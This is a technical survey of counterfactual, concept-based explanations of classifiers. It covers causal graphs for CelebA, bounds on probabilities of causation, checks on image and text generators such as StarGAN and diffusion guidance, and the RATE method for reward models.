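In the CelebA graphs, either a large language model or Bjøru and colleagues chose the direction of each arrow. A language model's answer reflects general knowledge, so it is reliable where that knowledge is, as with age and grey hair. But asking which of two concepts causes the other assumes that one of them does, which may be false for some pairs in CelebA.

Age and gender are one such pair. Suppose a population consists of 100 young women, 100 old women, 100 young men and 100 old men, and a collection includes 80 of the young women, 20 of the old women, 50 of the young men and 50 of the old men. Age and gender are unrelated in the population, but in the collection 80% of the women and 50% of the men are young. An arrow from gender to age would then imply that some young women would have been old if they had been men. Bjøru and colleagues avoided this by requiring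 age and gender to be independent in the graph.

This decision is sensible, but it goes against the data. Missing arrows are the part of a graph that data can test most directly, and age and gender are correlated in CelebA, which would normally count against the graph. Many standard search methods, including those compared in *Causal Structure Learning*, would not have suggested selection as the reason for this correlation, because they assume that no unmeasured variable determines which cases enter the sample.

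Removing the arrow doesn't correct other effects of selection either. For example, if film studios rarely cast grey-haired women, the calculated probabilities of grey hair are still too low for women in general.

The arrow from gender to smiling, which Bjøru and colleagues kept, may also reflect selection. We can't tell from CelebA whether women smile more often than men or magazines prefer to print pictures of smiling women. Comparing every picture from a photo shoot with the ones that magazines chose would help answer this.

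None of the interventions that Bjøru and colleagues report changes a person's gender, so this arrow doesn't affect their published figures. The arrows from make-up to a pointy nose and arched eyebrows do affect the figures, because they make the total effect of make-up larger than its direct effect. Researchers could easily test these arrows by putting make-up on people chosen at random, photographing them, and asking annotators who don't know the purpose of the study to label their noses and eyebrows.

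Bjøru and colleagues also ruled out an arrow between smiling and a big nose. This choice is more debatable, because a smile widens the nose and the labels describe how the nose looks in the picture. Adding a smile changed the label to attractive for 24.2% of young women labelled unattractive. If smiling makes noses look bigger, the calculation leaves out part of smiling's effect on that label, although the image generator may have widened the noses anyway.

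### Why experiments don't settle the functions

Even if we knew the right graph and could run any experiment, we would never see the same person both with and without the change. We can measure how many people would have grey hair if they were young and how many would if they were old, but not whether they would be the same people.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Suppose every structural causal model (SCM) that gives the same results as the true one in all possible experiments also agrees with it on every counterfactual. The counterfactual level then "collapses" to the level of intervention, and experiments are enough to answer counterfactual questions. The theorem states that if we drew an SCM at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing one with such a collapse would be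 zero. The same holds for collapse from intervention to association.

The exceptions are cases that leave no room for individuals to differ. For example, if an experiment shows that a light is always on when the switch is on and always off when the switch is off, we know whether this light would be on at this moment had the switch been in the other position.

Ibeling and Icard give a simple example of how models can agree on every experiment and disagree on counterfactuals. Suppose that 50 out of 100 patients survive with or without a treatment, and the other 50 die either way. Now change ten patients in each group:

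| Type of patient | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 50 | 40 |
| Survives only with treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Survives only without treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Dies either way | 50 | 40 |
| Total who survive with treatment | 50 | 50 |
| Total who survive without treatment | 50 | 50 |

In both models, the survival rate is 50% with treatment and 50% without it. But for a patient who died untreated, the probability that treatment would have saved them is zero in the original model and 20% (10/50) in the changed one.

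An assumption could rule out one of these models, but Ibeling and Icard prove that no assumption strong enough to determine such counterfactuals in general can be verified by observation or experiment. Their standard of verification is lenient. It requires only a series of tests that eventually accepts the assumption as the data grow if it is true, and whose probability of accepting it stays below a fixed limit if it is false. Conditional dependence between two variables meets this standard, but the assumptions needed for counterfactuals do not, even if researchers can run every conceivable experiment any number of times.

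The result is about verifying assumptions, and data can still refute some of them. For example, if fewer patients survive with a drug than without it in a randomised trial, the drug must kill some people, so the assumption that it never does is false.

With photographs, researchers often estimate the functions by training a generative model. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman call counterfactuals identifiable if all models that fit the data perfectly give the same answers. Their rotation example, described earlier, shows that such models can disagree even when the graph is known. Training can't resolve the disagreement, because the training objective measures only how well a model reproduces the data.

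### How far apart can the answers be?

The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't tell us whether the possible answers differ by 0.001 or by 1. For a yes-or-no cause and effect, we can calculate this. Let a be the probability of the effect without the cause, and b its probability with the cause, and assume that nothing confounds the two. Let s be the share of people who have the effect either way. Everyone belongs to one of four types:

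| Effect without cause | Effect with cause | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | s |
| No | Yes | b − s |
| Yes | No | a − s |
| No | No | 1 − a − b + s |

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share who would gain the effect among all who lack it without the cause:

PS = (b − s)/(1 − a)

An experiment gives us a and b but not s. However, none of the four shares can be negative, so s must lie between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). Inserting these limits gives

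max(0, b − a)/(1 − a) ≤ PS ≤ min(b, 1 − a)/(1 − a)

Tian and Pearl showed that bounds of this kind are sharp, which means that no narrower interval is possible without further assumptions.

For the dark-haired young woman in the toy population, a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, so the interval runs from 44% to 56%. Its endpoints are the two answers we found at the beginning with different assumptions about who goes grey.

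The interval is widest when a and b are both 0.5. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a patient who took a treatment and died, although a trial had shown that the treatment makes no difference to the chance of survival. If half the patients survive in each arm of the trial, the probability that this patient would have survived without treatment can be anything from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the treatment has no effect on anyone, and 1 if the treatment saves half the patients and kills the other half.

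For grey hair among women in CelebA, a is 0.001 and b is 0.075. The lower bound is therefore 0.074/0.999 ≈ 0.0741, and the upper bound is 0.075/0.999 ≈ 0.0751. The interval is narrow because almost no young women in CelebA have grey hair, so at most one in a thousand could lose it by growing old. If we assume age never removes grey hair, then s equals a and the probability is exactly the lower bound. This is why the five rules for grey hair that Bjøru and colleagues chose gave 0.074.

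In general, the interval has a width of

min(a, b, 1 − a, 1 − b)/(1 − a)

so it is narrow if the effect is rare with or without the cause, and the person we ask about is not unusual in lacking it. If very few people lack the effect, 1 − a is small, and the interval can cover everything from 0 to 1.

We can see this by asking different questions about the same CelebA figures. The intervals for people who start with grey hair come from the same table of four types.

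| Question | Interval from the data | With the five rules |
|---|---|---|
| Would a dark-haired young woman be grey if old? | 0.0741 to 0.0751 | 0.0741 |
| Would a dark-haired young man be grey if old? | 0.223 to 0.227 | 0.223 |
| Would a grey-haired old man be grey if young? | 0 to 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Would a grey-haired young woman be grey if old? | 0 to 1 | 1 |

The five rules answer the last question with certainty, although the data don't restrict the answer at all. The answer is plausible only because we know something about hair. Bjøru and colleagues warn that when a case's observed values are improbable, two models that fit the data can give opposite explanations, each with certainty. They add that reliable explanations can be especially important for unusual cases, for example when checking whether a classifier makes sensible predictions where it had little training data.

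### The intervals for CelebA

Bjøru and colleagues also calculated intervals for the classifier's output by considering every set of structural functions that fits their graph and the data:

| Intervention | With the chosen functions | Interval | If concepts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the woman in the photograph old | 0.121 | 0.121 to 0.138 | 0.0 |
| Making all young people old | 0.972 | 0.970 to 0.973 | 0.966 |
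| Adding make-up to young women | 0.410 | 0.401 to 0.442 | 0.353 |

The last two rows cover people whom the classifier had labelled young, and women without make-up whom it had labelled unattractive.

For the woman in the photograph, most of the uncertainty comes from glasses. The published results imply that about 2% of comparable young people and 7% of comparable old people wear them. If nobody stops wearing glasses with age, her probability of wearing them when old is about 0.051. If every young person who wears glasses would have gone without them when old, it is about 0.068. The second possibility is extreme, but some young celebrities may wear glasses for fashion and later stop. The assumption that people don't stop wearing glasses as they age is therefore less plausible than the same assumption about having grey hair.

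The interval is narrowest for the group of all young people. Making them look old changes nearly all of their labels regardless of what happens to their hair and glasses, so the functions for those concepts hardly matter. For the same reason, an explanation can be certain even when a concept is completely uncertain. If the classifier labels a woman old both with and without grey hair, we don't need to know whether she would have gone grey.

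In all three rows, the result for independent concepts lies outside the interval, so no functions that fit both the graph and the data can reproduce it. If the arrows are right, this is good evidence that ignoring them underestimates the total effects.

The intervals don't include uncertainty about the graph. If a hidden health factor causes both grey hair and glasses, as in the earlier example, the probability for the woman in the photograph could fall to 0.074, below the interval's lower end of 0.121. A narrow interval is therefore not enough to trust an explanation, although a wide one does show that the explanation depends on assumptions about individuals that the data can't supply.

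Whether an interval is too wide depends on its use. If we want to report only changes that would reverse the label with a probability of at least 0.9, any value between 0.970 and 0.973 passes and any value between 0.401 and 0.442 fails, so the exact functions don't matter in either case. If the interval ran from 0.2 to 0.95, whether we reported the change would depend on the choice of functions, and we could not justify that choice from the data.

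### Using more data to narrow an interval

When hidden factors influence who receives a treatment, combining an experiment with ordinary observations can narrow the bounds. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease but harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mostly to people with high blood pressure, who in this example all have the resistance. Converted to 1,000 patients, their figures are:

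| | Patients | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors prescribe the drug | 290 | 215 |
| Doctors don't prescribe it | 710 | 227 |
| Experiment: everyone takes the drug | 1,000 | 250 |
| Experiment: nobody takes it | 1,000 | 400 |

Giving the drug to everyone would reduce survival from 40% to 25%, even though in ordinary practice 74% of patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't.

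At most 35 of the 483 patients who died without the drug, or about 7%, would have survived with it. If everyone took the drug, 250 people would survive, and 215 of them are those who took it and survived in ordinary practice, which leaves 35. In the full model, the share is about 2%. From the experiment alone, we could conclude only that the drug would save at most 42% of those who die without it.

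Measuring more about each person can also narrow the interval. Suppose that half the patients in the earlier example, where treatment makes no difference on average, carry a certain gene. Among carriers, 90% survive with treatment and 10% without it, and these rates are reversed among non-carriers. Out of 100 treated patients, 5 carriers and 45 non-carriers die. Of the 50 non-carriers, 45 would survive without treatment and only 5 survive with it, so at least 40 of those who died would have survived untreated. The probability that a treated patient who died would have survived untreated is now between 80% and 100%, instead of between 0% and 100%. But if we learn that the patient was a carrier, the interval is 0–100% again, because the 5 carriers who died could include all or none of the 5 who would have survived untreated.

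*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops this approach for cases where researchers know only part of the causal graph. The standard method finds the lowest and highest probability allowed by any combination of individual responses that fits the data. Partial knowledge of the graph excludes some combinations, which can tighten the bounds. This would be useful for concept-based explanations, because researchers are often confident about some arrows, such as the one from age to grey hair, and unsure about others.

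### Assumptions that give a single answer

*Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) provides statistical methods for estimating the probability of sufficiency under either monotonicity or a form of conditional independence. According to its conclusion, both assumptions may fail in practice.

These assumptions can lead to different answers from the same data. For the dark-haired young woman in the toy population, monotonicity gives a probability of 44%. If we instead assume that a person's hair when young is unrelated to what it would be when old, the probability is 50%, the same as for any old person. More data would make each estimate more precise but would not bring the two closer together.

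For grey hair, monotonicity is the better assumption. A person's genes and health affect their hair at every age, so someone with dark hair at 30 is probably less likely than average to be grey at 60. Photographs of the same people taken decades apart would provide further evidence, since we could count how many lost their grey hair without dyeing it. The test would be imperfect because a person's circumstances can also change in ways unrelated to age, but it would be much more informative than photographs of different people.

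For other concepts, monotonicity is harder to defend. Make-up may make one person's nose look more pointed and another's less so, depending on how they apply it. Tian and Pearl proved that the answer calculated by assuming monotonicity is still a lower bound when the assumption fails.

We could also assume something weaker, for example that people who have the effect without the cause are at least as likely as others to have it with the cause. The probability of sufficiency then can't exceed b. This narrows the interval from 44–56% to 44–50% for the woman in the toy population, and from 0–1 to 0–0.5 when a and b are both 0.5. Weak assumptions like this are easier to believe and are often enough for an explanation.

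For concepts measured on a scale, researchers often assume additive noise. Each variable then equals a function of its causes plus an exogenous number:

v = f(causes) + u

Suppose a test score equals 50 plus two points for each year of training, plus u. Someone with five years of training scored 65, so their u is 5. With ten years of training they would have scored 50 + 20 + 5, or 75. There is only one answer because we can calculate u by subtraction. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman note that this is a special case of their result on outcomes that always increase with a single exogenous variable.

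Data can refute the assumption that noise is additive. If scores vary much more among people with ten years of training than among people with one year, u can't have the same distribution in both groups. But data that pass this test could also come from a different mechanism, such as one in which training reverses the order of individuals, so that those with the lowest u gain the most.

Additive noise can't model grey hair or glasses. If hair can only be 0 (not grey) or 1 (grey), and u differs between people, u must take exactly two values that are one apart. The sum of f and u can then be 0 or 1 for both young and old people only if f is the same for both, so age would have no effect. If u is the same for everyone, age alone would determine who has grey hair. Age actually affects grey hair without fully determining it, so a method that relies on additive noise doesn't apply to the CelebA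 concepts as they stand.

### When the graph is uncertain too

*CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes additive noise but not a known graph. It proves that, if all variables are observed and some technical conditions hold, each graph that fits the data implies exactly one answer to a counterfactual question about an individual. Any uncertainty that remains with unlimited data comes from differences between the answers these graphs imply.

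Such disagreement can be large. Suppose that training and test scores have a correlation of 0.5, and that the relationship is linear with normally distributed noise. The data fit two graphs equally well, one in which training affects scores and one in which people with higher scores go on to get more training. We ask what an average person would have scored with training two standard deviations above average. The answer is one standard deviation above average under the first graph and the average score under the second.

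CAFE gives each possible answer a probability. Han and colleagues generated many artificial causal models with random graphs and functions, and trained a neural network on them to predict counterfactual outcomes for individuals. Given a new data set, a person's observed values and an intervention, the network returns a probability for each of 5,000 ranges of the outcome. In the training example, it would ideally return two peaks, at zero and at one standard deviation. If both graphs were equally likely, the average would be 0.5 standard deviations, which is wrong under either graph.

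On six of seven artificial data sets with additive noise, CAFE had a lower average error than all seven competing methods. On one data set, where the typical change in the outcome was 0.74, its error was 0.15, compared with 0.42 for the next best method. On another, its error was 1.20, compared with 1.37 for predicting that the intervention would change nothing. Outperforming other methods therefore does not guarantee that an individual answer is close to the truth.

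When several graphs fit the data equally well, the probabilities CAFE gives them depend on how common each kind of model was in its artificial training data. A probability of 70% for one answer therefore partly reflects how Han and colleagues chose to generate those models. The separate peaks are more informative than their exact heights because they show which answers remain possible.

### Certifying that the remaining models agree

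We don't always need to find the one true model. If every model that could still be true gives the same answer to our question, we can accept the answer. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, developed a method for reaching this point with experiments:

1. List the candidate models that fit the observations.
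2. Find a permitted intervention for which at least two candidates predict different results. Each intervention has a cost, which depends on how much it changes, and the method considers only those below a limit.
3. Carry out the intervention on the real system, and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no permitted intervention separates the remaining candidates.

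If the original list included the true model, all remaining candidates agree with it on every permitted intervention, including untried ones. For yes-or-no variables, this is certain as long as the results contain no errors. If no candidate remains, the true model was not on the original list.

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that observation alone can't provide such a guarantee. Suppose two models fit all the observations but disagree on 40% of interventions. Any set of predictions will then be wrong on at least 20% of interventions under at least one of the models. More observations don't reduce this figure if they never include the situations in which the models differ.

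The researchers demonstrated the problem on images of three coloured digits, in which ink colour was correlated with digit size. Ordinary image classifiers trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the classifiers' predictions differed from labels based on the digits' shape in 26% of cases, and from labels based on colour just as often. The new method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish which features a classifier was using.

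This approach suits classifiers because researchers can run the same network on an image before and after each edit. They can't make a similar comparison for the woman in the photograph, because they see her hair at only one age. The method can therefore test a causal model of how a classifier uses hair and glasses, but not the functions that determine whether she would have had them at another age.

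Even for classifiers, the guarantee depends on the list of candidates. In some tests, a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate model relied on. The method could then issue a wrong certificate with no sign of a problem. Trying twenty more random edits exposed 69% of these wrong certificates.

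## Does the edited input change only what was intended?

The classifier receives a picture that a generator produces from the changed concepts, and it responds to everything in that picture. If the generator blurs the skin while turning the hair grey, and the blur changes the label, grey hair will wrongly appear as the cause in the explanation. This can happen even when the causal graph and structural functions are correct.

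The CelebA demonstration is especially vulnerable to unintended changes, because Bjøru and colleagues compare the label of an original photograph with the label of a generated one. The measured effect of the concept therefore includes any effect of regenerating the face. The autoencoder Goyal and colleagues used for single images had the same weakness.

### What the edit means

We can tell whether an edit went wrong only if we know what a correct one would look like. CelebA labels every face as young or not young, so the generator learns only two ages. Bjøru and colleagues point out that it may therefore change a person's apparent age even when the label stays the same, making a very young person look older or someone close to old look younger.

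Suppose a woman of 45 has the label "young", but the classifier has called her old. We ask whether it would have called her young without her glasses. The generator receives "glasses: no" and "young: yes", removes the glasses, and draws her as a typical young person of about 30. The classifier now calls her young, and the explanation attributes the change to the glasses, even though the edit also made her look younger. Bjøru and colleagues assumed that such unintended changes were negligible for the photographs they explained, but they expect them to matter in general, particularly for misclassified photographs.

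With text, researchers can describe an edit in words, which allows finer distinctions but also more misreadings. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) study reward models, which score the answers of language models and guide their training. To measure how much a reward model values helpfulness, they ask the language model GPT-4o to make answers more or less helpful without changing anything else. "More helpful" could mean more facts, a clearer explanation or a shorter answer. An instruction to add relevant information removes this ambiguity, but the experiment then measures a different concept. Reber and colleagues consider some ambiguity unavoidable, and they recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instruction until the edits look right.

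Some concepts don't apply to every input. One answer in the data contained a neutral question about how to fold clothes. After GPT-4o rewrote it to sound positive and then negative again, the question was about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". Another answer contained a question about what the user meant by "task rabbit". When GPT-4o was told to make this answer more positive, it explained what Task Rabbit is, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The new content probably contributed more to that increase than a cheerful tone did.

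The claim that helpfulness raises a score is therefore incomplete without the instruction used to produce the edits. Similarly, a claim about images is incomplete without a description of what the generator learned to draw for each label.

### How StarGAN redraws a face

StarGAN learns without before-and-after pictures of the same person. During training, classifiers must detect the intended concept values in its edited pictures, and StarGAN must also be able to restore the original photograph from the edited picture and the old concept values.

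The second requirement helps preserve the background and the person's identity. But it also rewards StarGAN for leaving traces of the old hair colour in the new picture, because these traces make the original easier to restore.

Bjøru and colleagues suspect that the grey-hair pictures were poor because CelebA contains so few grey-haired people. Very few of them are young, so StarGAN had almost no examples to learn from when generating young people with grey hair.

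Some of their published figures provide a further check. Adding glasses to people whom the classifier had labelled young changed 0.2% of the labels, and removing make-up changed none. StarGAN redrew all of those faces too, so redrawing alone rarely turns "young" into "old". This makes the 31.8% figure for grey hair more credible, but it doesn't rule out a fault that occurs only when StarGAN draws grey hair. The check also can't show whether the edits unintentionally make people look younger, because these people were already labelled young.

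A more direct check would be to redraw each photograph with all its concepts unchanged and compare the classifier's output on the redrawn picture with its output on the edited one. In the example of the 45-year-old woman, the classifier would already label the redrawn picture young with her glasses still on, so we would know not to attribute the change in label to removing them.

### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

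Monteiro and colleagues turned this kind of check into a set of three tests. They treat the generator as a function f(x, z, z′), which takes an input x with concept values z and returns a version with the values z′. The tests come from properties that counterfactuals have in every structural causal model:

- Composition: changing nothing returns the original, so f(x, z, z) = x.
- Effectiveness: the edited input has the requested concept values z′.
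- Reversibility: undoing the edit restores the original, so f(f(x, z, z′), z′, z) = x.

We measure composition and reversibility by the distance between the original picture and the returned one. To measure effectiveness, we need a trained classifier or a hand-written program that can extract concept values from a picture. We should also use it to check that the other concepts have kept their values.

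Monteiro and colleagues ran the tests on the randomly coloured version of their digits, again changing the digit but not the colour. One of the generators was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained against a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. They also tested two deliberately bad generators for comparison.

| Generator | Composition error | Reversibility error | Requested digit recognised | Colour error |
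|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original unchanged | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| Draws a new digit, ignoring the original | 19.04 | 19.04 | 97.1% | 1.3% |
| Variational autoencoder | 5.98 | 7.67 | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| GAN | 4.92 | 9.22 | 94.3% | 1.6% |

A generator that always returns its input unchanged gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility, because its output equals the original both when we request no change and when we request an edit and then reverse it. Only its effectiveness score is low, because the judge finds the requested digit in about one case in ten, when a random request happens to match the digit already there.

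In practice, a generator can leave its input almost unchanged. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, tested an earlier method, DiffSCM, on handwritten digits. DiffSCM had the lowest reversibility error of the six versions they compared, but a classifier recognised the requested digit in only 17% of its pictures.

Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024), in *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, explain why a generator can ignore a change to a concept value. Many generators are trained only to reconstruct their training pictures. If the code for a picture contains enough detail, the generator can reconstruct the picture without using the concept values, so nothing in training makes its output depend on them. Wu and colleagues therefore also train the edited picture to resemble real pictures that have the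 new concept value, and the encoder to recover the same unmodelled factors from the edited picture as from the original. In the tests by Rasal and colleagues, this method produced the requested digit 92% of the time but had the highest reversibility error of the six methods.

The first of these requirements can itself cause unintended changes. If most people with glasses were photographed in dim light, a picture edited to add glasses will resemble the real ones more closely if the edit also dims the light. Wu and colleagues assume that no hidden factor of this kind links the concept to the rest of the picture.

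A generator can also pass all three tests and still give the wrong counterfactual. With the second encoder in the earlier coin example, flipping the first coin changes (0, 0) to (1, 1), and flipping it back restores (0, 0). The first coin always has the requested value, and nothing changes when we request no change. An edit that removes a smile whenever it adds glasses, and restores the smile when it removes them, would also pass unless the judge also checked for smiles. The three properties guarantee that the edits are consistent with some causal model, but it may not be the right one.

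Even a perfect generator can fail the reversibility test, because some edits hide information needed to restore the original. If make-up covers a blemish, for example, the edited picture no longer shows whether there was one. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) left reversibility out of their comparison in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* because some edits can't be undone.

### When the judge has learned the same shortcut

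Effectiveness is the only one of the three tests that a do-nothing generator fails, so the evaluation depends heavily on the judge. Suppose again that people with glasses nearly always appear in dim light in the training data. A judge trained on this data may learn to detect glasses by the light, and a generator may learn to add dim light and draw the frames faintly or not at all. This generator would then get a perfect score, while another that added a perfect pair of glasses in bright light would fail.

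More test photographs from the same collection would not help, because the judge and the generator would still agree. If the explained classifier had learned the same shortcut, it would also respond to the dim light, and the results from all three networks would suggest that glasses matter.

This risk is common in practice. StarGAN's training uses classifiers to check its images, so a high score from a similar classifier mostly shows that the training worked. Melistas and colleagues trained their evaluation models on the same data as the generators, and acknowledge that they assume these models perform well.

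A check that can't rely on the same shortcut is better. Rasal and colleagues used programs that directly measure some properties of digits, such as slant and thickness. No such program exists for a smile or an attractive face, so people would have to label the edited pictures, ideally without knowing which edit the generator was supposed to make.

### How well do image generators do?

Melistas and colleagues compared three types of generator on digits, CelebA faces and brain scans. They tested a variational autoencoder, a GAN and a hierarchical autoencoder, which stores information about a picture at several levels of detail. The table gives the F1 score for the concept each edit was meant to change. F1 combines the share of pictures that should show the concept in which the judge detects it with the share of the judge's detections that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

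| Edited concept | Autoencoder | Hierarchical autoencoder | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Gender | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Age | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Baldness | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Beard | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

The hierarchical autoencoder did best overall, but its edits to age, baldness and beards were still unreliable. Melistas and colleagues attribute the poor results for baldness to the training data containing few bald people, and a shortage of examples is probably also the problem with grey hair. The unreliable age edits are more worrying for explanations like the one of the woman's photograph. Bjøru and colleagues used a different generator, StarGAN, so these scores don't apply to their pictures, but they are a reason to measure how well StarGAN changes age.

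The measure of distance can also mislead. On CelebA, the GAN had the lowest composition error when Melistas and colleagues compared pictures pixel by pixel, although it visibly altered people's faces and backgrounds. With LPIPS, a distance based on features a neural network extracts from the pictures, the hierarchical autoencoder had a much lower error (0.063, compared with 0.290 for the GAN). In one test with several concepts, the GAN's pictures were the most realistic of the three but didn't preserve the person's identity, so they can't explain why a classifier labelled the original person young.

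In one brain scan, the researchers tried to reduce the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The hierarchical autoencoder reduced it, the ordinary autoencoder left it unchanged, and the GAN increased it. An explanation based on the GAN's image could be wrong about the direction of ventricle volume's effect.

No generator in the comparison did well on every measure, partly because a generator that keeps more of the original also tends to keep more of the old concept. Monteiro and colleagues generated faces with a hierarchical autoencoder whose code had 42 parts. When they recovered all 42 from the original photograph, the composition error was 3.7 and smile edits had an F1 score of 0.85. When they recovered only eight and let the model fill in the rest, the F1 score rose to 0.93, but the composition error rose to 20.9.

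### Diffusion models and stronger edits

Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures step by step. To edit a photograph, we run the process backwards with the old concept values until the photograph becomes noise, then remove the noise with the new values. The noise represents the unmodelled factors.

Diffusion models often respond too weakly to the requested concepts, so researchers usually add guidance. At each step, the model estimates the noise twice, once with the concept values z′ and once without any (written ∅), and exaggerates the difference:

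ε_guided = ε(∅) + ω · (ε(z′) − ε(∅))

where ε is the estimated noise. If ω is 1, this is the ordinary estimate. Larger values make the requested concepts more pronounced.

Guidance brings back the conflict between changing the concept and preserving the person. When Rasal and colleagues edited smiles in CelebA photographs, guided edits with a basic diffusion model had F1 scores between 0.97 and nearly 1 across several settings, and the LPIPS distance between the edited picture and the redrawn original was 0.11 to 0.16. When the researchers added a code for high-level features such as facial structure and kept it fixed during the edit, the distance fell to between 0.07 and 0.08, but the F1 scores also fell, to between 0.94 and 0.96.

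In early experiments, changing a smile sometimes also removed a person's hair or glasses. This happened less when the generator was also given labels for whether the person was male, bald, or wearing lipstick or a hat, and these labels were held fixed. This is a practical reason to give a generator more concepts than the explanation uses, but the method works only for labelled attributes.

Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, show that guidance itself causes some of these side effects. The model receives all the concept values together, including those that should stay the same, and a single ω exaggerates all of them. In one example, an edit meant only to add a smile made the person look older and added glasses. An age classifier might well label that picture old, and the explanation would attribute that label to the smile.

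Their solution is to divide the concepts into groups and give each group its own ω:

ε_guided = ε(∅) + Σ_m ω_m · (ε(z′_m) − ε(∅))

where z′_m contains only the concepts in group m. One group consists of the changed concept and everything downstream of it in the causal graph, and gets a large ω. The other concepts form a second group with a smaller one.

Xia and colleagues measured side effects by how much more easily a classifier could recognise attributes after an edit that should have left them unchanged. They used AUC in percentage points, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When they changed the patient's sex on chest X-rays, the unwanted increase was 10.7 points with ordinary guidance, 9.0 with a hierarchical autoencoder, and 0.6 with separate weights. For smile edits on CelebA at strong guidance, their separate-weights method and the earlier method of Rasal and colleagues both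 made smiles about 13 points easier to recognise. The side effect on gender was a 3.0-point increase with the earlier method and a 1.5-point decrease with separate weights, meaning that gender became slightly harder to recognise.

These results are good evidence that a single weight does damage, because the researchers changed only the guidance and kept the same trained model. The method still depends on the causal graph to sort the concepts into groups. If the graph wrongly omitted an arrow from age to grey hair, grey hair would be in the group meant to stay the same. The method also can't protect a feature such as lighting if it is in neither group.

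### Rewriting a text twice

Reber and colleagues designed their method, RATE, to make side effects cancel out rather than to prevent them.

Suppose GPT-4o corrects typos whenever it rewrites a text. If we compare the original with the rewrite, we measure the effect of changing the concept plus the effect of the corrections. RATE therefore rewrites the text a second time to restore the original concept value, and compares the two rewrites. Both have their typos corrected, so the corrections can't affect the comparison.

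Let R be the reward model's score, and Re(y, w) the rewrite of text y with concept value w, where w is 1 if the text has the concept and 0 if it doesn't. For a text that has the concept, the estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for a text that lacks it,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

RATE averages these differences over many texts. Since the instruction is to change nothing else, the average is the concept's direct effect, not its total effect.

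To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose a concept that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typos to the reviews that did. Two of their examples show what happens, with typos in 30% of the words of the first review:

| Original review | Original score | One rewrite | Two rewrites | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
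| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

With a single rewrite, starting with a vowel seems to lower the first review's score by two points, when the typos are what lower it. Across the whole data set, the errors of both the single-rewrite method and the plain difference in average score between the two kinds of review grew as the researchers added more typos. RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

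A second test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of a review's length, which should be close to zero. As the correlation between length and positive sentiment in the data increased from zero to perfect, the plain difference changed a lot. The single-rewrite estimate was small but became increasingly negative, and RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

### Why the errors cancel

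Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction. The second is that they add to the score without interacting with the concept, so that

R = A(concept, unaffected features) + B(side features)

After the first rewrite of a text that has the concept, the score is A(0) + B(s₁), where s₁ are the side features the rewrite produced. After the second, it is A(1) + B(s₂). Since s₁ and s₂ come from the same distribution, B(s₁) and B(s₂) have the same average, so the expected difference between the scores is A(1) − A(0), the effect of the concept. With n texts, the error in the estimate is proportional to 1/√n.

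The proof holds for each text separately, so in principle we could explain a single score by repeating the rewrites many times and averaging. But for a yes-or-no label, the second assumption usually fails. Suppose a classifier says yes when a score is above zero, a text starts at −1.5, and the concept and tidier writing each add 1. Adding the concept to the original text raises the score to −0.5, so the answer is still no. Adding it to the tidied text raises the score from −0.5 to 0.5, so the answer changes to yes. RATE would report that the concept changes the answer, which is true of the tidied text but not of the original. Explanations like those for the CelebA photographs are about yes-or-no labels, so the same trick would not necessarily correct them.

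The first assumption is also stronger than it looks, because it requires s₁ to be unrelated to the side features of the original text. If GPT-4o corrected only half the remaining typos each time, a review with eight typos would have four after one rewrite and two after the next. RATE would then compare a text with two typos to one with four, which would reduce the error from comparing eight with four but not remove it.

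The second rewrite must also restore the original concept value. One answer in the data, labelled as not positive, described bouillabaisse as a great example of a seafood soup. A positive rewrite hardly changed its score (from 0.100 to 0.102), but when GPT-4o rewrote the text again to reverse the edit, the soup became "a disappointing example" and the score fell to 0.051. RATE's estimate is 0.052, compared with 0.002 from one rewrite, because RATE compares the positive rewrite with the critical one, although the original contained no criticism.

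### Does it matter for real reward models?

Compared with RATE, the plain difference overstated the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness on several leading reward models, and understated the effect of sentiment. One model was meant to correct an earlier model's bias towards long answers. The RATE estimates suggest that it reduced this bias less than it had seemed to, and that its developers may have accidentally made it penalise complexity.

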